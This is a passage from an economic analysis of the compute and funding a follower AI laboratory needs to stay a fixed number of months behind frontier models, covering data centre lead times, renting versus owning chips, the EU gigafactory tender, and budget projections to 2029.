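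Z.ai's $216 million was roughly 3 percent of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute over the same twelve months. According to the formula, a laboratory with 3 percent of the frontier's compute should be about 17 months behind at a = 3 and 11 months behind at a = 10. The best Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. Z.ai didn't always have the best Chinese model, so its lag was probably longer than seven months, but it is unlikely to have reached 17 months.

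At a lag of seven months, the formula gives 23 percent of the frontier's compute at a = 3, about eight times Z.ai's share, and 12 percent at a = 10, about four times its share. The comparison of individual models left gaps of similar size unexplained, and distillation, careful engineering and tuning to benchmarks could be among the causes in both cases. A fourfold saving at a = 3 would cut the six-month budget from $7.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

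A first budget shouldn't assume such a saving, so the estimate from OpenAI's spending is the safer choice. Adding staff and other costs, at 1.4 to 1.7 times R&D compute, gives the 2026 total before any spending on serving users.

| Lag | R&D compute ($ billion) | Total without serving users ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10–13 | 14–23 |
| 6 months | 4–7 | 5.5–12 |
| 12 months | 0.6–2.1 | 0.9–3.5 |

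The totals for a twelve-month lag are the least reliable, because some costs don't fall as the lag grows. A laboratory that spent $600 million on compute and $240 million on everything else would have to cover a complete research team, data and security with the $240 million. MiniMax and Z.ai managed with less, but they paid Chinese salaries.

### How fast the leaders' spending grows

These budgets are for 2026 only, and the spending they are based on is rising quickly. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Based on the prospectus, it spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025.

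Spending and computing power don't grow at the same rate. If each dollar bought 49 percent more computing power every year, in line with the trend in chip prices, OpenAI's tripled spending would buy about 4.5 times as much. That is close to the fourfold growth of its fleet. The same calculation gives sixfold growth for Anthropic, which is probably too high because Anthropic has been paying unusually high prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half of the company's third-quarter compute, $5.0 billion, was under short-term commitments, which the prospectus describes as costing "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

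Anthropic's contracts suggest that the growth will continue for at least another year. Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, in the twelve months from October 2026. That is about 3.3 times its compute spending in the previous twelve months. Hutcheson (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute.

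Anthropic can sustain this partly because its customers pay for it. Its compute costs equaled 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 percent in the second, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. So even Anthropic's revenue was growing more slowly than its spending on compute.

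## Ordering hardware before the size of the frontier is known

A laboratory that starts building a large data centre in January 2027 will probably not be able to train on it until early 2029. By then, the compute needed to maintain the same lag will have grown about 6-fold at g = 2.5, 16-fold at g = 4 and 25-fold at g = 5. The laboratory therefore has to choose the size of its site before anyone knows how large the frontier's runs will be.

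Matching GPT-6 Astra six months late, in March 2027, takes 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a = 3. About 58,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs could supply that in six months at 30 percent utilisation. Staying six months behind in March 2029 would take the equivalent of 360,000 of these GPUs at g = 2.5, 920,000 at g = 4 and 1.4 million at g = 5. The highest figure, which covers only the final training run, is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly the planned capacity of Meta's Hyperion site.

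### How long a data centre takes to build

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, from the first visible land clearing to the day the campus reaches one gigawatt. By default, it allows 150 days between finishing a building's roof and switching on its first computers, and longer if cooling or power is not ready. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of build times from just over one year to about 3.6 years. According to Quartz (2026), xAI was aiming for 12 months at Colossus 2.

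A public laboratory outside the US will probably take longer. The build times come from American sites and leave out the work before land clearing, such as finding a site and securing a grid connection. Power is also scarcer in smaller countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about 5 percent of average generation capacity in the US but 90 percent in the UK. One gigawatt would therefore be about 3 percent of British capacity, which is possible but would not be a routine planning decision.

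Epoch AI also expects lead times to lengthen with every tenfold increase in compute. At g = 4, the compute a follower needs grows tenfold every 20 months.

### What a wrong forecast costs

A forecast has to cover the build time plus the length of the training run, minus the lag. With a two-year build, a six-month run and a six-month lag, that is two years.

Suppose the laboratory plans for frontier compute to grow 4× a year (g = 4), but it grows 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval. After two years the frontier's runs are 36 times their original size instead of 16 times, so the laboratory has too little compute by a factor of 2.25. Having too little compute by a factor of k adds ln k ÷ ln(g × a) years to the lag. With g = 6, the added lag is 3.4 months at a = 3 and 2.4 months at a = 10. The table repeats the calculation for other lags.

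| Planned lag | Forecast period | Shortfall | Actual lag, a = 3 | Actual lag, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.25 years | 2.5× | 6.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 months | 2 years | 2.25× | 9.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 12 months | 1.5 years | 1.8× | 14.5 months | 13.8 months |

The same mistake roughly doubles a three-month lag but adds only 15 to 21 percent to a twelve-month one. A laboratory with a longer lag doesn't have to forecast as far ahead, because the model it has to match will be finished sooner.

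Overestimating growth costs money. If the laboratory plans on g = 4 and growth slows to 2.5, it has 2.6 times the compute it needs for a six-month lag. At a = 3, the surplus would in theory bring it almost level with the frontier. It probably could not learn the leaders' methods fast enough to get that close, but it could use the spare chips for experiments or rent them out. A shortage is harder to fix, since new capacity takes another two years to build.

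Reasonable forecasts of the frontier differ enough to affect how much hardware to order. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the chips behind GPT-4 with those due at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas in 2026 and gets growth of 3.55× a year in raw computing power. Over two years that is a factor of 13, half of what the 5× trend gives. It also calculates that the 400,000 to 500,000 chips expected at the site could pre-train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra's run was less than a third of that size, so even an accurate count of chips doesn't reliably predict how many a laboratory will use for one run.

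Followers can get some idea of the frontier's future size by watching the leaders build data centers. A six-month frontier run that finishes two years from now has to start in 18 months, probably at a site already under construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits. The 13 American sites it covered in late 2025 held only about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered by then.

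### Ordering the building first and the chips later

A laboratory can reduce the risk by committing to the building early and ordering the chips late. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimates that a one-gigawatt facility costs about $10 billion and its chips another $20 billion. These prices are older than Epoch AI's total of $38 billion, but they suggest that most of the spending can wait until the laboratory orders the chips.

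A laboratory that would need one gigawatt in two years if g = 4 would need 1.56 gigawatts if g = 5. Building and equipping the larger site from the start would cost $17 billion more than the smaller site. Putting up the larger building but waiting to order the additional chips would cost $5.6 billion more than the smaller site, and the laboratory would buy those chips only if the frontier grew fast enough to require them. Waiting a year to buy them would also get it about 49 percent more computing power per dollar.

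Installing the chips need not take long. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave cut the time between delivery and paid use from about three months to weeks during 2025. But the plan depends on a supplier willing to deliver hundreds of thousands of chips at fairly short notice, and the leaders will be competing for the same chips.

### The shortest lag an imitator can reach

A pure imitator waits for a leader to release a model, works out how the leader made it and only then starts training. Even with plenty of compute, it lags by at least the time these steps take. Epoch AI allows about three months for the training run. If working out the methods takes two months and testing takes one, the imitator releases its model about six months after the leader.

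Two months for the methods may be optimistic, since academics needed seven months in all to come close to AlphaFold 2. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, but it built R1 on V3, so it did not have to repeat the pre-training. The training run may also take longer than three months, since frontier runs have been getting longer. If the imitator's run took six months, like Astra's pre-training, its model would come out nine months after the leader's.

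The gap between finished models is wider still. If the leader takes 114 days to release its model, as Cloutier and colleagues assumed for Fable, an imitator with a three-month run finishes almost nine months after the leader. With g = 4 and a = 3, the imitator needs 16 percent of the frontier's compute. Extra chips could shorten only the run, and twice as many would cut it from three months to six weeks at best.

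A laboratory can avoid this minimum by developing methods in parallel with the leaders and starting its run before they release anything. Moonshot appears to do this. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released only 64 days behind the public frontier, less than the three months a run takes. Even if K3.1 was partly an update of an older model, Moonshot must have done much of the work before it could study the model it matched.

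A developer working in parallel has to pay for a full programme of experiments, some of which will fail. For a six-month lag in 2026, R&D compute would cost $2–4 billion more if final training runs took the same small share of spending as at OpenAI instead of the larger share at MiniMax. The difference is a rough estimate of the cost of working independently. It may be too low, because MiniMax runs many experiments of its own.

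### Renting, owning and sharing

An imitator that can rent chips at short notice doesn't have to forecast the frontier. The model it wants to match already exists, so it can estimate the FLOP it needs and rent enough chip-hours to supply them. Renting also makes a shorter run affordable, because using twice as many chips for half the time takes the same number of chip-hours.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the leaders, also rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is about twice what a follower would need to match Astra by March 2027.

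Getting hardware quickly costs more, however. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and a share in Colossus 2. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the rate would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent an hour, against about $2 on a long contract. The true rate is lower because the payment also covers the share in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Rents in general had risen by about 30 percent during the year.

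Renting at short notice will also get harder as runs grow. Staying six months behind the frontier in early 2029 would take 2.3 million H100-equivalents at g = 4, more than the largest site in the world has today. Cloud companies are unlikely to keep that much hardware idle in case a customer needs it. The follower would have to commit years ahead, so it would still need a forecast.

Owning hardware is cheaper than renting it if rents hold steady or rise, as they did in 2026. An H100-equivalent costs its owner about $1.06 an hour over five years, before interest, while renting one costs $2 an hour today. But if rents fall in line with the price-performance of new chips, they will drop to about $0.40 in the fifth year and average $1.05 over the five years, so owning saves nothing.

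Ageing chips are less of a problem for a laboratory that stays a fixed number of months behind the frontier than for one that stops growing. If a laboratory quadruples its computing power every year, three quarters of that power always comes from chips less than a year old. A laboratory whose funding levels off is soon running old chips, which use more electricity than new ones for the same work.

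Owning chips is more secure than renting them. The operator of a rented data centre controls the machines that hold the follower's model, and the largest operators are American. A government that can order a company to cut off foreign users of a model could presumably also order one to cut off foreign renters of chips. An owner still depends mainly on American companies for the most advanced chips, but a supplier that refuses to sell new chips can't easily take back the ones it has delivered.

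Shared public supercomputers are cheap for their users and under public control, but they are too small. EuroHPC JU, Europe's joint supercomputing body, had procured 12 supercomputers by July 2026 and was overseeing 19 "AI factories", which offer computing power and support to companies and researchers (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The most powerful AI factory appears to have about 25,000 advanced chips. Even if these chips were as fast as Astra's, the run to match Astra by March 2027 would occupy all of them for 14 months. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* commits up to £2 billion to public computing until 2030, shared among all users. A public laboratory could use such machines for early experiments while it waits for its own.

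### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union's plan for AI "gigafactories" shows how long a public purchase can take. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced four on 11 February 2025. Each would have around 100,000 chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then in preparation, according to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

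By June 2025, 76 groups had expressed interest, and the Commission planned to open the official call in the last quarter of the year (European Commission, *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025). But the EU first had to change the law. The Commission proposed the change on 15 July 2025, and it was adopted on 16 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted position on proposal for a regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*. EuroHPC JU opened the call on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites, with bids due on 12 November.

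Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived. In November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline again, to 4 February 2027, for the four medium-sized sites so that governments could finish their national budget procedures. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the December date for the three large sites. Bidders were still forming groups that month. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) names Nokia and Telia as members of one group.

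The winners must begin operations within 18 months of signing their contracts. When the call opened, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the expected start date. If the later steps slip by as much as the deadline has, the medium-sized sites will open around autumn 2028, more than three and a half years after the announcement. Construction would take less than half of that time.

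The planned number of chips has hardly changed since the announcement. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimums of 75,000 chips for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one. If growth after Astra is fourfold a year, the compute used in frontier runs would grow about 50-fold, from 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to 1.9 × 10²⁸ in September 2028. Faster chips make up for only a small part of this growth, perhaps a factor of three.

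A large site will also open without its full number of chips. In the first phase, it needs at most twice as many chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory, or about 50,000, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Suppose such a site opened in September 2028 with chips twice as fast as Astra's and used all of them for a single six-month run. The run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as much as OpenAI used for Astra two and a half years earlier. At g = 4, that is 3 percent of the frontier's compute in March 2029, a lag of 17 months at a = 3 and 11 months at a = 10.

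A public laboratory could not count on having the whole site. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private consortia will finance the sites, while the EU and its member states commit in advance to buying computing time. The EU can pay at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the member states must at least match its contribution. If together they get a third of the capacity, a training run on that third would be 22 months behind the frontier at a = 3 and 15 months at a = 10. Open Future adds that American cloud companies may be major customers of the sites, and that the services they run there may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions.

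Combining sites would help. The seven sites together would have at least 600,000 chips after the second phase, and developers already spread some training runs over several clusters, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the EU intends the gigafactories for thousands of companies and researchers, and most of the money for the second phase depends on a budget the EU has not yet adopted.

The second phase is also less flexible than it looks. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, which predates the call, allows building in stages but includes no decision point between funded stages at which a consortium could stop. The minimum size of the second phase is a multiple of what Europe's best AI factory has now. A laboratory that had promised to stay a fixed number of months behind the frontier would instead need a contract that let it set the size of the second phase after seeing what the leaders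 had built.

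## Whether the budget shrinks or grows from year to year

On present trends, a follower's budget grows from year to year. Better methods and cheaper chips make any given model less expensive to train, but the follower has to match a bigger model every year. To keep its lag constant, a laboratory has to spend about 2.7 times as much each year as the year before if frontier training compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), and about 3.4 times as much if it grows fivefold.

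### The growth rule

A follower with a lag of one year has to match GPT-6 Astra in September 2027, using the methods of 2027. In September 2028 it has to match whichever model leads in September 2027, using the methods of 2028. If g = 4, the second target took four times as much compute to train as Astra did.

The follower can use a year's worth of better methods each time. If methods improve threefold in both years, it needs 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first model and 1.6 × 10²⁷ for the second. If they improve tenfold in both years, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 4.8 × 10²⁶. The second model takes four times as much as the first in either case. A steady efficiency gain (a) therefore sets the level of the budget but has no effect on its growth. It affects growth only when it changes:

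growth in the follower's compute = g(then) × a(then) ÷ a(now)

"Now" is the latest year, and "then" is the year that ended one lag earlier. The first two terms describe the frontier the follower has to match, and a(now) describes the methods the follower can use. Dividing the result by price-performance (h) gives the growth in cost, which is g ÷ h if the efficiency gain is steady.

If the leaders pay the same prices for computing power as the follower, their spending on their largest training runs also grows by a factor of g ÷ h a year. The follower's budget then grows as fast as the leaders' training budgets did one lag earlier. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training is rising 3.5× a year, close to the 3.4× that g = 5 and h = 1.49 imply.

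Single years can differ widely from this average. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2025, and Astra took about 1.2 × 10²⁷ thirteen months later. A laboratory that matched each a year late would need 18 times as much compute for the second as for the first. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but if the true figure is three times as high, the increase is still sixfold. Price-performance also improves unevenly. According to Epoch AI, it was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With g = 4, a follower's costs would rise fourfold in a flat year and twofold in a year when price-performance doubled. A funder that approves money one year at a time needs a reserve for years when costs rise faster than average.

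### Cost curves for the three goals

The growth rule applies to a fixed lag, whereas the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of a × h each year. With h = 1.49, that factor is 4.5 at a = 3 and 15 at a = 10.

A laboratory with a flat budget can buy 1.49 times as much computing power each year while the frontier's runs grow fivefold. The lag it adds each year, in years, is

ln(g ÷ h) ÷ ln(g × a)

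With g = 5, this is 5.4 months at a = 3 and 3.7 months at a = 10. The table covers three laboratories that each spend $1 billion in 2026 and start six months behind the frontier. Amounts are in millions of dollars at constant prices.

| Goal | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability, a = 3 | 1,000 | 224 | 50 | 11 |
| Fixed capability, a = 10 | 1,000 | 67 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
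| Fixed lag of six months | 1,000 | 3,360 | 11,300 | 37,800 |
| Flat budget | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lag under the flat budget, a = 3 | 6 months | 11 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| Lag under the flat budget, a = 10 | 6 months | 10 months | 13 months | 17 months |

The fixed-capability rows include only the cost of computing power. No laboratory could run on $300,000 a year, and a country that wanted to keep the ability to retrain a 2026 model would also have to pay the people who know how to do it.

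If growth at the frontier slows to g = 2.5, the rate at which chip supply grows, the cost of a fixed lag rises 1.7× a year instead of 3.4×, and a developer on a flat budget falls only two to three months further behind each year. The cost of a fixed capability does not depend on g.

### The 2026 budgets projected to 2029

The next table starts from the 2026 budgets for R&D compute and multiplies them by g ÷ h for each of three years. The low end of each range assumes a = 10 and the high end assumes a = 3. Amounts are in billions of 2026 dollars.

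| Lag | 2026 | 2029, g = 2.5 | 2029, g = 4 until 2028, then 2.5 | 2029, g = 4 | 2029, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10–13 | 47–63 | 120–160 | 190–260 | 380–510 |
| 6 months | 4–7 | 19–34 | 48–87 | 76–140 | 150–270 |
| 12 months | 0.6–2.1 | 3–10 | 8–25 | 12–40 | 24–79 |

Staff, data and other costs would add 40 to 70 percent if they stay in proportion to compute. The projection also assumes final training runs keep their current share of R&D spending.

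The case in which growth slows in 2028 is the most plausible of the four, because the leading laboratories probably can't keep growing faster than the world's chip supply until 2029. If frontier growth dropped to 2.5× in 2028, a laboratory one year behind would not slow down until 2029, because it would spend 2028 matching the frontier's fourfold growth of 2027. This delay helps with planning, since the laboratory's funder always knows next year's target.

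One way to check the faster cases is to work out what the leaders themselves would have to spend. If OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 grows by a factor of g ÷ h each year, it reaches about $240 billion in 2029 at g = 2.5, $970 billion at g = 4 and $1.9 trillion at g = 5. At g = 4, a single company would be spending about 3 percent of current US GDP on compute. According to an Epoch AI essay written soon after DeepSeek released R1, total US spending on computing hardware was about 0.6 percent of GDP, down from a peak of about 1 percent in 2000.

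### If the leaders' spending stopped growing

A constant-lag budget shrinks if frontier compute grows more slowly than price-performance, so that g is below h, or 1.49. The leaders would then be spending less on training each year. If they kept their spending flat, g would equal h and the follower's budget would level off.

A chip shortage alone is unlikely to push g below 1.49. The computing power of new AI chips is growing 2.5× a year, and that growth would have to slow much further first. A withdrawal by investors is a more likely cause, because investors can pull out faster than factories can close. But Anthropic has already committed to more than tripling its compute spending over the twelve months from October 2026, so it would have to break or renegotiate contracts to cut its spending before 2028.

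Compute spending has so far risen more than a thousandfold while methods improved rapidly, according to the Epoch AI essay. Many people expected better methods to cut spending when DeepSeek trained a strong model cheaply, but the essay gives two reasons why they can increase it. A better method raises the performance a developer can expect from a very large run, which makes the run more attractive. Cheaper AI can also replace other inputs such as human labour, so customers buy more of it.

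The essay also describes how this could end. Spending on computers grew faster than the US economy until 2000, then fell as a share of it after the dot-com crash, when most people who wanted a computer had one. Similarly, if nearly everyone had a model good enough for routine work, a method that halved the compute for that work would halve spending on it. The author expects AI to avoid this pattern by automating jobs, in which case spending could in principle rise towards labour's share of the economy, about 60 percent. The case that a follower's budget will shrink therefore depends on AI turning out to be less useful than its developers hope, and a government that believed this would have less reason to want a laboratory near the frontier.

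A slowdown could also make a follower's compute needs grow faster before they grow more slowly. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, methods improve more slowly when compute for experiments grows more slowly. If growth in both experiment compute and frontier training compute fell from 4× to 2.5× a year, the annual efficiency gain would fall from 3× to about 2.1×. For the first year, a follower with a twelve-month lag would still have to match frontier models from before the slowdown, but its methods would be improving at the new, slower rate. Its compute would have to grow 5.8-fold that year (4 × 3 ÷ 2.07) instead of fourfold. After that, the growth would fall to 2.5× a year.

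### If the leaders agreed to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A binding limit on that pace would be the surest way to shrink a follower's budget.

If a limit froze the frontier at one level, the capability the follower has to match would stop rising once the lag had passed. The follower's costs would then fall by a factor of 4.5 to 15 a year. Slowing the frontier can also shrink the budget, because the follower's costs fall whenever the frontier's effective compute grows by less than a factor of a × h a year. The frontier has been gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). With g = 4, the budget would start to shrink if a limit held the frontier below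 about 8 points a year at a = 3, or 10 points at a = 10. A 40 percent slowdown would be enough in either case.

This assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate and that followers can use them. Whether the improvement continues at that rate would depend on how the limit is designed. A cap on a finished model's capabilities would leave researchers free to reduce the compute needed for training. A cap on R&D compute, which Tadepalli favours, would also slow the search for better methods, so the follower would save less compute. The follower would also have to know that the leaders' unreleased models complied with the limit. Otherwise, it might reduce its efforts while they moved ahead.

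No such limit is in force, so a funder can't include one in a budget. The funder could reasonably add to the laboratory's contract a clause that cuts funding if a limit takes effect.

### If methods improve faster every year

Under the growth rule, the budget can also shrink if a(now) is much larger than a(then), because the follower saves more on this year's target than it saved on last year's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided evidence in November 2026 that methods are improving faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

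METR measured the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis. When METR included other laboratories' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

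METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so in the growth rule all of it comes from a surprisingly large rise in a. With g = 4 and a = 3, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Doubling the pace makes that 12² = 144-fold, and if compute still grows fourfold, a must have risen to 36. Starting from a = 10, the same calculation gives 400. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly argues that for capabilities to advance twice as fast, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because they are only one of the two sources of progress.

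A 36-fold efficiency gain is within Epoch AI's 80 percent range of 2 to 50, but a 400-fold gain is far outside it. Either a was closer to 3 than to 10 before the acceleration, or the pace of progress hasn't doubled. Under the estimate that the pace rose 1.4-fold, a rises only from 3 to 8, or from 10 to 44.

Suppose that a did jump from 3 to 36 and that followers got the new methods immediately. The compute required by a laboratory six months behind would fall by 42 percent over the next six months instead of doubling. After that, a(then) would also be 36, so the fourfold annual growth would resume from the lower level, and a single acceleration of any size would therefore give only a one-time saving.

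The budget will keep shrinking only if improvement in methods continues to accelerate. With g = 4, the annual efficiency gain would have to rise by a factor of more than 2.7 over each period equal in length to the lag. For a lag of one year, the gain would have to rise from 36-fold to 97-fold in the following year, which would speed up the frontier by another 20 percent. For a lag of six months, it would have to reach about 260-fold within a year, a speed-up of 40 percent.

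The evidence on whether this will happen is mixed. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help them more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. She roughly estimates that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers work as if they were about ten times faster. Anthropic's staff reported figures as high as twelve in informal polls, though METR gave these figures little weight.

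METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its R&D compute to keep its faster researchers supplied, and that counting this expansion brings AI's share below half. If he is right, a follower that bought access to the same AI assistants would get only part of the speed-up and would need more chips for experiments to get the rest.

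### Why the same lag becomes a larger gap

If the frontier speeds up, a laboratory that stays a fixed number of months behind will offer its users models that trail the frontier by a wider margin in capability. At 14 ECI points a year, a follower six months behind is 7 points behind. If the frontier moves twice as fast, the same six months become a 14-point gap, equal to a full year of progress at the earlier rate.

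To stay 7 points behind, the follower would have to cut its lag to three months. With g = 4 and a = 36, a three-month lag takes 29 percent of the frontier's compute, the same share as a six-month lag at a = 3. So the funder could keep the 7-point gap with the same share of the leaders' compute, provided the follower had the new methods. But three months is too short for a laboratory that waits for a leader's release before starting work, so the follower would have to work in parallel with the leaders.

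Users of public models may not have seen this acceleration yet. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as steady progress with one jump at Mythos, and that the faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. A contract that defines the lag relative to public models would not account for the gap opening inside the companies.

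An earlier acceleration was publicly visible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Followers coped well with that acceleration, since DeepSeek had its own reasoning model within about four months of OpenAI's preview. They may find it harder to copy an acceleration that comes from a leader using its own unreleased models to do research.

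### If the leaders keep their gains secret

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the redactions.

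If the leaders' secrets leak after a fixed delay, the follower needs a larger budget, but the budget's growth stays at g ÷ h. Methods that never reach the follower are a much bigger problem. Suppose the leaders' methods improve 36-fold a year and the follower's only threefold. To keep the same lag, the follower's compute would have to grow 48-fold a year (4 × 36 ÷ 3) and its costs 32-fold. Nobody could pay that for long, so in practice the lag would grow.

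A follower can avoid this by making the discoveries itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on how fast to develop AI, considers a laboratory that starts τ months late and does all its own research. Because computing power keeps growing, the late laboratory can follow the same path with a smaller share of its compute. In the paper's example, starting one year late reduces the share from one half to one eighth. The late laboratory also uses its own best model as a research assistant, so it gets the same speed-up as the leader, a year later.

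For a separate follower, this means using a quarter of the leader's R&D compute to stay one year behind, or half to stay six months behind. In 2026 that would have cost about $6 billion or $12.5 billion, respectively, compared with $0.6–2.1 billion or $4–7 billion for a follower with full access to the leaders' methods. Complete secrecy would therefore make a one-year lag three to ten times as expensive, but costs would still grow at the usual 2.7× a year after 2026, as long as the follower's researchers were as good as the leader's had been a year earlier. That would be hard for a new public laboratory to achieve.

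Pilz and colleagues point out a similar problem with hardware. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, and their teams probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. If the savings stay inside those companies, a follower's h is lower than the leaders', and its costs grow faster than theirs. With g = 4 and h = 1.2, the cost of keeping a fixed lag would grow 3.3× a year instead of 2.7×.

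Among released models, there is no sign so far that secrecy is leaving followers behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best released models when it came out in November 2026. But this is weak evidence that followers are keeping up, because the comparison leaves out the unreleased models in which METR found the acceleration.

### Whether cheap models eventually catch up anyway

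All of these calculations treat a month of lag as equally important in every year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a month of lag will matter less and less. They expect "meek" models, which are trained on a small, constant budget, to approach the performance of the best models even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially.

The argument starts from the scaling law for a model's error in predicting text:

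L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining avoidable error, so the absolute improvement gets smaller each time. The paper compares two developers that both start with $1,000. Both benefit from better chips (1.4× a year) and better methods (2.8× a year), but only the leader also increases its spending, by 3.6× a year. The leader's error falls quickly at first and then slows as it nears 1.7, while the other developer's error keeps falling towards 1.7.

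The table uses the paper's figures to calculate the difference in error, and adds how far behind the constant-budget model is in time.

| Years since the start | Difference in error | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The difference in error peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, while the lag grows by almost six months every year indefinitely. Both can happen because, once the error is near its floor, even a decade of progress hardly changes it. This does not reduce the computing power a laboratory needs to keep a promised fixed lag, but it is a reason to ask whether a fixed lag is worth that much computing power.

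Whether the budget shrinks or grows depends on which measure of performance the funder cares about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper from the same group, proves that constant-budget models always catch up on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, they catch up only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which few useful measures do. The ECI rises with the logarithm of compute, so constant-budget models don't catch up on it. At the frontier's present pace and with g = 5, a laboratory on a flat budget would fall another four to six ECI points behind every year.

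The same ability can have a ceiling in one use and none in another. The paper describes two software engineers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Success can't exceed 100 percent, so a cheap model will eventually serve this engineer about as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and a larger model will always be able to take on a longer one. In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans has no use for a better program, but someone who wants to beat other programs still needs every improvement.

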